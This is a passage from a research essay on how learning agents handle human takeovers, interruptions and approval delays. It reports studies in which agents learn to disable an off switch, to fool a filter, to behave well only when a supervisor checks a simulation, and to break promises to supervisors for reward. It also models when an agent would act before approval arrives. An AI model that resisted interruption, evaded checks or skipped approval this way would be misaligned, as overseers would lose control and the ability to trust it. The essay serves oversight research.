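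The early takeover gives the robot an example of what to do when it is 30 centimetres off and heading outwards. The late takeover gives its first example at 2 metres, where the right action is to brake hard. The robot has no example for the 20 drifting steps before that, so on its next patrol it will probably drift again and then brake in front of the tree. The distracted supervisor might steer back to the middle, past the 30-centimetre mark, but the robot would then be heading inwards, which is a different state.

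HG-DAgger only copies the expert, so it doesn't use the robot's mistakes as examples of what to avoid. An earlier method by Spencer and colleagues, expert intervention learning (EIL), treats the steps shortly before a takeover as bad and steps without a takeover as good. This works well if the expert takes over promptly. But for the takeover at step 25, EIL with a window of five steps would mark steps 20 to 24 as bad and steps 5 to 19 as good, even though the robot was drifting from step 5 onward. A window of 30 steps would also mark steps 1 to 4 as bad, even though the robot had done nothing wrong yet.

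### Using the lateness of each takeover

Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), accounts for how late the expert was. It assumes that she keeps a running total of the agent's errors over a window of recent steps, for example 30, and takes over when the total exceeds an *intervention threshold*, α. If each drifting step adds 1 to the total, she takes over at step 8 with a threshold of 2 and at step 25 with a threshold of 19.

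The method has to estimate these costs, and it does so by comparing stretches of driving. Suppose one stretch led to a takeover, and another did not, although the expert's threshold was the same or lower. The first stretch must then have had the higher total cost. If the learned costs of the two stretches add up to C₁ and C₂, the model's probability that the first cost more is

exp(C₁) / (exp(C₁) + exp(C₂))

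For total costs of 3 and 1, this probability is 88%. Training adjusts the costs to make the known orderings more probable. Steps 1 to 4 look like ordinary driving that rarely leads to a takeover, so they should get a low cost and the drifting steps a high one. To keep the costs realistic, training also adds random noise to the expert's actions and fits the cost to the size of the noise.

The policy then learns to copy the expert where she drove and to choose low-cost actions in every state, including those without a demonstration. People can't state their thresholds exactly, so the experts rated each takeover from 1 to 4. A rating of 1 meant a minor mistake by the agent, and 4 meant the takeover came too late to prevent a crash or the agent had already crashed.

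Human experts supervised a car in three simulated traffic settings. A run ended early if the car crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side.

| Setting | Result with HG-DAgger | Result with LfDI | Ended early, HG-DAgger | Ended early, LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway (distance in simulator units) | 510 | 928 | 85% | 34% |
| Roundabout (task completed) | 61% | 72% | 36% | 24% |
| Intersection (task completed) | 52% | 51% | 45% | 40% |

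On the highway, EIL covered a distance of only 130, and every run ended early. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to EIL's assumption that states without a takeover are safe, which is false when takeovers come late.

LfDI had more information than HG-DAgger, including the experts' ratings and extra drives without supervision. Without the extra drives, its highway distance fell to 833 and 50% of runs ended early. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' ratings with the thresholds they had asked the experts to aim for, the distance fell to 706 and 58% of runs ended early. Both results are still better than HG-DAgger's, but they suggest the method depends on people reporting their own lateness fairly accurately.

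The driving experiments compare ways of using late corrections, so they don't show how much the delay itself harms learning. To measure this, Zhu and colleagues trained HG-DAgger on a simulated humanoid body, varying the delay but keeping the amount of data the same. The body was too difficult for people to control, so an expert program supervised it.

| Delay of takeovers | Average reward | Early-termination score |
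|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

Prompt takeovers produced about 25% more reward than late ones and less than a third as many early terminations. The rewards had standard deviations of about 200 to 320, so the ranking is more certain than the exact size of the differences. On the high-delay data, LfDI reached a reward of 3,863, recovering about three fifths of the reward that HG-DAgger lost.

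### Trust and the speed of intervention

Zhu and colleagues suggest that successful training could make experts take over later. As the policy improves, experts trust it to recover from small errors and wait longer before stepping in. Their takeovers then contain fewer examples of how to avoid those errors, so the policy keeps making them. The experiments built in this feedback loop by raising the target threshold as training went on, so they don't show that trust makes people slower. Some experts did wait to see whether the car would recover, while others failed to react in time.

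*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a Yale study, found the opposite effect of competence. The researchers asked 60 people to correct a robot arm that placed coloured shapes into holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in 75% of trials for half the participants and in 25% for the other half. When the arm's movements made its goal clear, people corrected the better robot after 13.6 seconds on average and the worse one after 14.8. They also missed 2.8% of the necessary corrections with the better robot and 11.3% with the worse one. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a competent robot and give a poor one the benefit of the doubt. Knox and Stone had similarly conjectured that trainers raise their standards as an agent improves.

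However, each participant saw only one level of robot competence, in a session of about an hour, and a robot that fails a quarter of the time gives people little reason to stop watching. The loop concerns a supervisor whose robot improves over weeks. It is plausible in that setting because, as noted earlier, people make more automation bias errors when automation is consistently accurate. Even then, the loop would probably slow improvement more than reverse it, as long as the early corrections stay in the training data. Visible mistakes would also give the supervisor a reason to pay attention again.

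People can correct a robot late for reasons other than trust. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) analysed 3,585 corrections by 120 people on the same kind of task. Many came near the end of the movement, when they gave less information because the robot had almost finished. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) found that eight people supervising simulated robots tended to step in after progress had stalled, and that a single bad action poorly predicted when they would step in. A stall takes several steps to become visible, so some delay is unavoidable.

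*Q-OIL* also shows how a takeover can lead training to credit the wrong action. The method gives the agent a bonus for the supervisor's corrective actions so that it will try them. Ordinary training would pass part of that bonus back to the mistake that caused the takeover. With a discount factor of 0.9, a bonus at step 8 would add 73% of its value to the return from the error at step 5. Teegavarapu and colleagues prevent this by keeping two estimates of future return. The first includes the bonus for the corrected step only. Training uses the second, which leaves the bonus out, to value everything that follows a step.

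### From takeovers to approvals

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang et al., 2026) comes closest to testing approval before action on a physical robot. The operator wore a headset that showed the next 1.5 seconds of a robot arm's planned motion, so they could take over before a mistake happened. For comparison, the operator also corrected the robot without the preview. Policies trained on the corrections made with the preview made about a tenth as many movements to recover from errors that had not occurred. This supports the explanation in the path example, since late corrections contain more recovery movements for the robot to copy.

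With plain copying, the success rate with the preview was higher on two tasks, lower on one and the same on another. When training also used the robot's rejected plans as examples of what to avoid, the preview gave better results on all four tasks. On towel folding, success was 68% with previewed corrections and 36% without, though each figure comes from only 25 attempts. Plain copying worked best with a mixture of early and late corrections, so late ones are still useful, perhaps because a robot that gets into trouble needs to know how to get out.

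None of these experiments trained an agent on late approvals. Jiang and colleagues' robot acted 20 times a second, while a coding agent may take a few large steps and then wait minutes for an answer, so the effects would probably differ in size. But the same gap in the training examples should appear wherever an agent learns only from the states in which a person responds.

Approval under consent avoids part of the problem. The robot asks about one action, which can't do any damage while the supervisor is deciding. A slow answer still lowers the return if waiting is penalized, but it refers to the same action as a quick one would. However, the log has to store the answer with the state in which the robot asked. If it pairs the "yes" from 02:14:45 with the camera picture from that moment, and the figure has already left, the robot will learn that locking an empty gate earns approval.

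The drift returns if only some actions need approval. Suppose a coding agent misreads its task at step 5, edits files without asking until step 24, and requests permission to change a database at step 25. The user rejects the request within two seconds, but her answer comes 20 steps after the mistake and refers only to the database. An agent that learned from this rejection alone might stop proposing the database change but keep misreading similar tasks. An earlier checkpoint, such as approval of the plan, would give the user a chance to correct the misreading before the edits began.

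A rejection also provides less information than a takeover because it doesn't show what the agent should have done. Jiang and colleagues' training method needs both the rejected plan and the operator's correction, starting from the same state. An approval system could collect similar pairs by letting supervisors edit proposals before approving them, although this would take more of their time.

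## Which learning methods take human overrides into account

A rejection or a takeover changes what the agent does at that moment and may also change what it tries later. If the patrol robot loses reward whenever the supervisor blocks it, training might teach it to avoid her. Training might also produce the same policy as if she had never stepped in. The outcome depends on the learning algorithm and how the software logs a blocked action.

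### Interruptions that shouldn't change the policy

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, a human shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. The average reward for going out for a box falls to 0.5, which gives the robot more reason to stay indoors and sort, even though the human only wanted to bring it in from the rain.

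Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if interruptions during training don't prevent it from learning the policy that would be best without them. In their model, the agent's behaviour is a mixture of two policies:

θ × I × π_INT + (1 − θ × I) × π

Here π is the policy the agent is learning, and π_INT is what it does during an interruption, such as standing still. I is 1 when someone has pressed the stop button and 0 when no one has, though it can also take values in between. θ is the probability that the button works. It has to start below 1 and then rise towards 1, because an agent that humans always stopped in the same place would never find out what lies beyond that place. The agent is safely interruptible if π eventually earns as much as the best possible policy would earn with no further interruptions.

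The definition is about what the agent learns from being stopped, not whether it obeys, because the software forces it to stop either way.

Ignoring interruptions reduces the return if they continue. In another of Orseau and Armstrong's examples, the discount factor is 0.5 and a safe action gives a reward of 0.9 at every step, for a return of 1.8. A second action gives a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 2 without interruptions, but it leads to a state where humans can interrupt. If the interruptions take effect at least half the time, its return drops to 1.75 or less, but a safely interruptible agent still chooses it.

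Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning, a standard algorithm, is safely interruptible. Sarsa, another standard algorithm, is not, but a small change makes it safely interruptible. They also describe an idealized agent that no real computer could run, which learns in every deterministic computable environment and is safely interruptible in a weaker sense. This agent is a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-driven agent must resist being stopped.

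### What each algorithm learns from a blocked action

Q-learning and Sarsa both keep an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return from taking action a in state s. After each step, they move this estimate towards the reward received plus γ times the value of the next state. They differ in how they value the next state, which determines whether overrides affect the policy.

The model by Langlois and Everitt shows the difference. In it, the executed action comes from P_A(a | π, s) instead of directly from the policy. Suppose the patrol robot can continue its round along the fence, for a reward of 7, or through the courtyard. In the courtyard it can cross fast for 10, cross slowly for 8, or stop for 0. The supervisor allows every slow crossing but stops half of the fast ones. The example leaves out discounting and random exploration.

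*Q-learning* estimates the courtyard's value from the best action available there. When the supervisor stops a fast crossing, the software logs "stop" with a reward of 0, so the estimate for "fast" remains 10. The robot enters the courtyard, tries to cross fast every time, and earns 5 on average. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without overrides, as long as the robot keeps trying every action in every state during training.

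*Sarsa* values the next state by the next action instead of the best one. With overrides, "the next action" can mean either the action the policy picks or the action that actually occurs. *Virtual Sarsa*, the change that Orseau and Armstrong proposed, uses the policy's pick, which is "fast", so it learns the same policy as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action that occurs, which is "fast" half the time and "stop" the other half. It therefore values the courtyard at 5 and takes the fence route.

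If empirical Sarsa did reach the courtyard, it would still try to cross fast, because its estimate for "fast" is also 10. Its estimates account for later overrides but not for the one that its current choice may trigger. Langlois and Everitt show that in some environments no policy satisfies both of empirical Sarsa's conditions, so their convergence proof applies only where such a policy exists.

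*Direct reward maximization* compares whole policies by their total reward, ignoring the individual steps, and keeps the best. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy and favour the more successful versions, work this way. In the courtyard example, this method would select a slow crossing, which earns the most reward.

| Method | Route | Choice in the courtyard | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
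| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | Courtyard | Fast | 5 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Fence | Fast, if it were there | 7 |
| Direct reward maximization | Courtyard | Slow | 8 |

### Avoiding the supervisor and avoiding the trigger

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two incentives that overrides can create. An *adversarial state incentive* favours states in which overrides constrain the agent less. The fence route is a mild example; hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch would be more serious. An *adversarial policy incentive* favours actions that don't trigger an override in the current state, such as the slow crossing. Empirical Sarsa has only the state incentive, direct reward maximization has both, and Q-learning and virtual Sarsa have neither.

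The slow crossing may be what the supervisor wants, despite the word "adversarial". If she stops fast crossings because they endanger people, it is useful for the robot to learn to slow down. But if she notices fast crossings only by the sound of the motor, the robot could learn to cross fast and quietly. The incentive favours anything that prevents the override, whether or not it removes the danger. Langlois and Everitt mention an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to fool a trained filter meant to block its bad actions. In their own test with a supervisor who checked a simulation of the agent, an agent trained by direct reward maximization learned to behave well in the simulation and badly outside it.

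Langlois and Everitt identified these incentives from diagrams of cause and effect. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) warn that such diagrams are reliable only if everything except the agent's decisions keeps working the same way when other parts of the system change. A supervisor who steps in less as the robot improves would break this condition. The warning applies to the analysis of incentives but not to the proof that Q-learning converges, which doesn't depend on the diagrams.

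When several agents learn together, one agent can also learn from interruptions of another. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives a hypothetical example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control and brakes, which slows both cars and reduces their reward. Bob's car learns to follow so closely that Adam is afraid to brake. Bob never interrupts his own car, so its learning algorithm treats Adam's braking as ordinary traffic.

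El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that leaving interrupted observations out of the training data solves this problem if the cars can detect the interruptions. Giving each car an algorithm that is safely interruptible on its own does not solve it. Orseau and Armstrong caution that removing interrupted histories can itself bias learning, so a developer would have to check that the conditions of the proof hold. Two patrol robots that share a supervisor might have a similar problem, because attending to one leaves her less time for the other.

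### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents two small tests that show the benefits and drawbacks of ignoring overrides. In each, the agent moves around a grid one square at a time and gets 50 points for reaching a goal.

In the off-switch test, the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach the goal, and it has a 50% chance of being stopped there for the rest of the episode. It loses a point at every step, so an interrupted episode ends with a score of about −100. Pressing a button on a short detour disables the interruption and raises the expected reward, but Leike and colleagues want an agent that does not press it.

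In the whisky test, the agent passes a flask and gains 5 points immediately if it drinks. It then moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the goal, so a good agent should avoid the flask.

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network algorithms. A2C, which adjusts the policy directly to raise the reward, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, did not press it but drank the whisky. When they gave Rainbow the Sarsa update instead, it avoided the whisky. Langlois and Everitt later ran slightly modified versions of both tests with simpler algorithms.

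| Method | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Yes | No |

No method passed both tests, because the human's interruption and the whisky both make the agent execute an action that its policy did not choose, and the learning algorithm handles both in the same way. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal, so it counts the flask as 5 points with no drawback. It ignores the effect of interruptions in the same way, so it does not learn to press the button that disables them.

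Langlois and Everitt designed these tests to bring out the difference. They biased the random moves after the whisky away from the goal, because random movement alone does little harm on a very small grid. In the off-switch test, some runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, which they attribute to a fixed learning rate.

Implementation details can also change the result. Rainbow normally learns from the actual rewards of several steps at a time, but Leike and colleagues limited it to one step. They report that with three steps it quickly learns to avoid the whisky, presumably because the actual rewards include the effects of the random moves. By the same reasoning, a multi-step version might also learn from human overrides, so a developer can't assume that an agent ignores overrides just because its algorithm is a form of Q-learning.

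### Logging a wait as an override or as a state

Rainbow ignored the off switch only because Leike and colleagues changed their code to log the action that the agent executed. If the software instead logs the action that the policy proposed, the same Q-learning algorithm treats the override as part of the environment and takes it fully into account. In the courtyard example, the log would then show a reward of 10 for "fast" half the time and 0 the other half. The estimate for "fast" would fall to 5, so the robot would learn to cross slowly for a reward of 8.

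Langlois and Everitt point out that a designer could use this choice to make one algorithm pass both tests, by treating the human's interruption as an override and the effect of the whisky as part of the environment. This works only if the change to the action depends on the current state and the proposed action, and not on what the policy would do elsewhere.

The same choice arises when the software holds an action until the supervisor approves it. Suppose the patrol robot takes one step per second, γ is 0.99, and locking gate 6 earns 10 points. The supervisor takes 45 seconds to answer. The robot could instead park in front of the gate, which needs no approval and earns 8 points.

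If the software treats the hold as an override, it logs "wait" for 45 steps and then "lock". Q-learning estimates the return from "lock" at 10, because in the log the reward always follows "lock" immediately. The robot therefore keeps proposing to lock the gate. It learns that waiting lowers the return, but not that proposing to lock the gate leads to waiting.

If the software instead logs "request lock" as an action, followed by 45 steps in a state called "request pending", the return from asking is 10 × 0.99⁴⁵, or about 6.4. Q-learning now assigns a higher value to parking, because the robot has learned from the approval delay. If the robot had a way to lock the gate without asking, the delay would count in favour of using it.

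Treating every hold as an override removes that incentive, but it also prevents the robot from adapting in useful ways, such as sending its request earlier. Orseau and Armstrong leave open a similar problem, in which humans interrupt an agent at 2 a.m. every night and the agent should prepare for the interruption without resisting it. They suspect this may require a completely different solution. Approval delays are also predictable, since every request causes one.

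A designer could try to separate the effect of the delay from the effect of the answer by logging the wait as a state and a rejection as an override. In the example, the return from asking would be 6.4 however often the supervisor rejected the robot's proposals. The robot could then plan around the delay without learning to avoid rejection, but it would also keep making proposals that she always rejects. This follows from the update rule, but none of the experiments above tested it.

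### Do language-model agents behave like reward maximizers?

The convergence proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action. Langlois and Everitt's experiments also used tables, and Leike and colleagues used small networks on grids of at most 10 by 10 squares. A language-model agent has far too many possible states for a table, and developers usually train it with *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the policy directly in ways that should increase the reward. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes three common ones, PPO, RLOO and GRPO, as ways of maximizing the expected reward, sometimes with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier policy.

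A2C, a policy-gradient method, learned to disable the off switch, which suggests that policy-gradient training takes overrides into account, as direct reward maximization does. But the two approaches gave different results in one of Langlois and Everitt's experiments. Several algorithms chose between actions worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment tended to execute whichever actions the policy made least likely. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, earned −0.54, slightly less than the −0.46 of Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa. Langlois and Everitt leave a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

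The log may again be part of the explanation. A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it. If the method credits the executed action as though the policy had chosen it, the update may no longer point towards a higher total reward. If it credits the proposed action, and the supervisor responds only to that proposal, the override is part of the environment and the usual theory applies.

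Language-model agents tend to fit the second case. *The Law of Stop* (2026) points out that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that runs it, so an output that calls for sending an email is only a request. *Sapien* (2026) describes a system that checks each request against a policy for the task and returns any denial to the agent so that it can correct itself. The denial becomes part of the text the model reads next, and therefore part of the state. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) similarly models a user's decision to accept or reject a suggestion as a step in the environment.

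*MENTOR* (2026) describes a safety system that can either explain a blocked call in text or mask the forbidden words while the model is still generating the call. Masking is closer to an override in Langlois and Everitt's sense, because it changes the model's choice before the choice is complete.

Policy-gradient training on transcripts that contain denials should therefore teach an agent to avoid denials whenever they lower the reward. No published experiment appears to test this by training the same language model with and without human overrides. The closest recent evidence concerns the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs during training.

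In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in its reinforcement learning. They trained some copies of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and other copies on documents in which the reverse is true. Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

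| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on what it believed would earn reward. Across 14 coding tests, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training, though more strongly in some tests than others. This supports the view that more reinforcement learning makes language models act more like reward maximizers. However, these versions had received no safety training, and Højmark and colleagues varied the model's beliefs about the grader, not whether a supervisor blocked its actions.

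Studies of shutdown are less informative about learning. *ShutdownMod* (2026) lists many recent experiments on whether frontier models resist shutdown or evade oversight. Tests of finished models can show that resistance occurs, but not whether the models learned it from interruptions during training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites questionnaires by Perez and colleagues in which models with more training on human feedback more often expressed a preference to avoid shutdown. A stated preference is weak evidence of what a model would do, and this training may not have included interruptions.

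A fall in overrides during training isn't evidence of avoidance either. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), robots learned five manipulation tasks with help from people and other programs. In one task, the share of time that the learned policy was in control rose from 36% to 91%. But its success rate without help also rose, from zero to 88%, so the robot probably needed less help because it had improved. To detect avoidance, an experimenter would have to check whether overrides fall faster than mistakes do.

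Developers who use policy-gradient methods could change the reward instead of the algorithm. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes a reward by Cullen and colleagues that trains agents to be *neutral* about how long an episode lasts, so that they are equally likely to bring about each possible length. A neutral agent gains nothing by preventing a shutdown. In gridworlds, agents that use neural networks became almost perfectly neutral while remaining almost as useful as possible. Neutrality might not help with approval delays, because a 45-second wait can use up part of an episode without changing when it ends. An agent that tries to be as useful as possible in the time it has would still do better without the wait.

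## When an agent learns to act before approval arrives

An agent that loses reward while it waits for approval can avoid the loss by acting without asking, or by asking and then acting before the answer comes. Training doesn't always teach it to do either. If the agent also loses reward for the harm it causes, it can end up with more reward by asking and waiting, because the approver may stop an action that would have lowered its reward more than the wait did.

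### Preemptive action and what resembles it

*Preemptive action* means acting without asking, or before the answer arrives, because waiting lowers the return. Suppose the patrol robot's rules require it to ask before locking a gate, but the gate motor works without approval. The robot sends a request and locks gate 6 ten seconds later, before the supervisor has answered. The action is preemptive if the robot does this because locking early earned a higher return in training. A software fault that returned a false "yes" would lock the gate just as early, but that would not be preemptive, and a faster supervisor would have made no difference.

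Now suppose the motor has a lock that only the supervisor can release. The robot would have to defeat the lock to shut the gate early, for example by replaying an old release code. It might do that to save time, as before, but it would be breaching security. An agent can act preemptively without such a breach when nothing enforces the rule that it must wait for approval.

An agent that uses authority it already has isn't acting preemptively. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes an approval gate that blocks actions covered by a "deny" rule, lets through those covered by an "allow" rule, and sends only the rest to a person. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts actions by risk instead. The agent may search the web or read files without asking, but high-risk or irreversible actions require explicit approval. For medium-risk actions, the user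 gets a notice and a short window, such as 30 seconds, in which to cancel. The agent has authority to complete such an action only after the window closes without a cancellation.

The robot can also do useful work while it waits. It might drive to gate 6 so that it can lock the gate as soon as the supervisor agrees. If she says no, it drives away and nothing has changed. But if it parks across the gateway before she answers, it has already done most of what it asked permission to do. Preparation becomes preemptive when a "no" would come too late to prevent the effect that needed approval.

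### When asking pays

A calculation shows when an agent that maximizes only its return should stop asking for approval. Suppose a proposal is harmful with probability p. Carrying out a good proposal adds V to the return, and carrying out a harmful one subtracts H. Asking subtracts c and takes d steps. The approver passes every good proposal and rejects a share h of the harmful ones, and a rejected proposal adds nothing.

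An agent that acts at once expects to earn

(1 − p)V − pH

If it asks first, it expects

γᵈ × [(1 − p)V − p(1 − h)H] − c

Asking is therefore better if

pH × [1 − γᵈ(1 − h)] > (1 − γᵈ)(1 − p)V + c

The left side is the harm that the agent avoids by asking. The approver catches most of this harm, but some of it merely comes later and so counts for less. The right side is what the agent loses because good actions come later, plus the penalty for making the request.

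Suppose a harmless action earns V = 10, a harmful one loses H = 40, a proposed action is harmful with probability p = 0.1, asking for approval subtracts c = 0.1, and rewards are discounted by γ = 0.98 per step. Acting at once then earns 9 − 4 = 5 on average. If the approver catches 90% of harmful proposals, asking earns 8.5 when the answer is immediate, 5.09 when it takes 25 steps and 4.99 when it takes 26, so the agent stops asking when the delay reaches 26 steps. If the approver catches 13.6%, the rate of Anthropic's testers, the agent stops asking at 5 steps.

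| Catch rate, h | Return from asking, immediate answer | Loss from the first step of waiting | Wait at which the agent stops asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8.50 | 0.17 | 26 steps |
| 0.6 | 7.30 | 0.15 | 19 steps |
| 0.3 | 6.10 | 0.12 | 10 steps |
| 0.136 | 5.44 | 0.11 | 5 steps |
| 0.05 | 5.10 | 0.10 | 1 step |

The exact limits depend heavily on the discount factor. If γ is 0.999, the agent stops waiting at 523 steps with the careful approver and at 84 with the careless one. The careful approver still has about six times as long to answer.

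Careless approval and slow approval compound because both reduce the advantage of asking over acting alone. With an immediate answer, asking the careful approver earns 3.5 more than acting alone, while asking the careless one earns only 0.44 more. With the careless approver, the advantage is 87% smaller but the loss from each step of waiting is only about a third smaller, so a short delay is enough to eliminate the advantage. The two problems probably also occur together in practice, since a supervisor with a long queue answers late and has less time to read. An agent that asks too often lengthens that queue.

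Hurrying the supervisor can make the agent ask more without making anyone safer. At a wait of 5 steps, the agent keeps asking as long as she catches slightly more than 16% of harmful proposals. Suppose a site cuts the wait from 25 steps to 5, and her catch rate falls from 90% to 17% because she has to rush. The agent would still ask every time and the log would contain no unapproved actions, but the share of harmful proposals that go ahead would rise from 10% to 83%.

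If the agent can tell risky proposals from safe ones, it can decide case by case whether to ask for approval. With the careful approver and a wait of one step, it should ask whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.8%. This threshold rises to 5% with a wait of 10 steps and to nearly 14% with 45. Some selectivity is useful because it spares the supervisor repeated requests about safe actions, such as using the floodlights. But here the threshold rises with the supervisor's workload, so the agent might ask before operating a gate on a quiet night and operate the same gate without asking on a busy one. Above a 20% chance of harm, acting without approval loses points on average, so the agent would do better to drop the proposal than to act alone.

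The calculation assumes that the learner accounts for the wait, but some algorithms don't if the software logs the wait as an override. The agent also has to discover that it can act without asking. If a lock prevents it from doing so throughout training, it never gets the higher return and has no direct experience that would favour acting without approval.

### When the reward leaves out the harm

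So far, the robot's mistakes have reduced its own reward. Suppose instead that a harmful lock-out does 40 points of damage to the site but doesn't affect the robot's reward. Then H is 0 for the robot, and so is the left side of the inequality. If asking involves any penalty or delay, it can never be the better choice for the robot, however careful the supervisor is.

Some reward functions give points for any finished task, even a harmful one. If every completed action earns 10 points, an agent that acts at once gets all 10. An agent that asks first earns 9.0 with the approver who catches 90% of harmful proposals and 9.76 with the one who catches 13.6%, even when both answer immediately. The agent now has more reason to avoid the careful approver, because it loses 10 points each time she stops a harmful action.

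Better approvers should therefore make an agent more willing to ask for approval, but only if its reward accounts for the harm they prevent. If a company retrains its agent on completed tasks and leaves the incident team to handle any damage, better approvers may make the agent less willing to ask.

### Two learners with the same reward

The Oversight Game tests an agent whose reward does include a penalty for harm. At each step, the agent chooses whether to play or ask. In Overman and Bayati's lava test, the agent and the simulated human shared one reward, which subtracted 50 points for a safety violation, 0.1 whenever the agent asked, 0.1 whenever the human oversaw, and 0.05 for every step. A request and a check together subtract 0.2, so a single check that reliably prevents a violation raises the expected reward if the risk of that violation exceeds 0.4%.

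The violation rate fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Both players intervened about half the time at the start of training and 28.2% of the time by the end, so the agent learned to ask less often while becoming safer. The simulated human could recognize lava but did not know the way to the goal, and it corrected the agent by choosing a safe move at random.

Overman and Bayati also tested the game on 144 scenarios in which an assistant uses software tools to follow vague instructions. In one, the user asks for a first trade on a cryptocurrency exchange without giving an amount or saying whether to buy or sell. In another, the assistant could give the wrong guests access to a smart lock. After training on 114 of the scenarios, the agent asked in 99.4% of risky states and 3.9% of safe ones.

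Both players in this second test were language models with about 30 billion parameters, including the one labelled "human". Overman and Bayati leave tests with real overseers to future work. The test also assumed ideal approval. When the agent asked and the overseer stepped in at a risky state, the next state was always safe, and the answer took no extra time (h = 1 and d = 0 in the formula). Under those conditions the agent should ask about almost any serious risk, and it did. The experiment didn't test how soon the agent would stop asking if the overseer missed most of the dangers or took 45 steps to reply.

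In Overman and Bayati's game, the agent can act preemptively, and the human can't override it once it chooses to play. They designed the game this way to study settings where forcing an intervention is too burdensome or infeasible. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that gains by switching from asking to playing can't make the human worse off. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward.

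A cost of waiting that only the agent feels would break that equality. Overman and Bayati show that if each player's reward also has a private part of at most κ per step, the human's loss from such a switch is at most

4κ / (1 − γ)

For κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee allows a worst-case loss of 40 points, nearly as much as a full violation. The guarantee therefore becomes weak even when the agent's private impatience is small. However, violations still fell to zero in a further lava test where the two players had different costs.

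### A robot that expects a "yes"

An agent may also skip the request because it expects approval regardless of the facts. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives the example of a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. The robot's sensors detect that a bracket has partly collapsed and that the stack will probably fall, but the operator on the floor can't see this.

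A safe retrieval is worth 430 to the operator and a hazardous one costs her 840. She knows only that 30% of such proposals are hazardous, so on average the retrieval looks worth having:

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

If the robot asked, she would approve. She would step in only if she thought the chance of a hazard was above 34%. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot doesn't ask, and the stack falls.

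The operator weighs the odds correctly with what she knows, but she doesn't treat the robot's request as information. If the two had an understanding that the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, she would know from a request that this retrieval is one of the bad 30%, and she would stop it. Tong calculates that such an understanding would be worth 96 points per proposal on average, even though the robot is only 50% sure that she minds about the hazard.

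This suggests making requests rarer rather than answering them faster. When a robot asks before every retrieval, the operator learns nothing from the request, so she relies on her general impression that most retrievals are fine. Rare requests could serve as a real warning, but only if they stayed rare and the robot used them honestly.

Tong's robot can only play or ask. Many real agents can also withdraw their own proposals, which would give the robot another way to prevent the accident. The example best fits systems in which one program proposes actions and a separate layer, which can't change the proposals, decides whether to involve a person.

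Tong then repeats the situation over many rounds with an operator who reacts to requests one round late. In the first round, the robot loses 100 by asking, she approves, and the hazardous retrieval goes ahead. From the next round on, she understands what a request means and stops each retrieval if she minds the hazard. Tong compares a robot that asks in every hazardous round with one that never asks. Without the lag, asking is better if the chance that she minds exceeds b\*, which is 100/840, or about 12%. With the lag, the threshold is b\*/γ.

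For γ = 0.98, one round of delay raises the threshold only from 11.9% to 12.1%. With a lag of n rounds the threshold is b\*/γⁿ, or about 30% for 45 rounds. Retrievals continue during this lag, whereas under consent the action stops until the answer comes. The lag is more like the several shifts a supervisor might take to learn which of the robot's alerts deserve attention.

An operator can also learn from the accidents. In the example, a hazardous retrieval causes a toppled stack or a dropped item 90% of the time, and a safe one never does. She would usually understand after one round, but she would lose a stack of goods.

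### Agents that learned to wait

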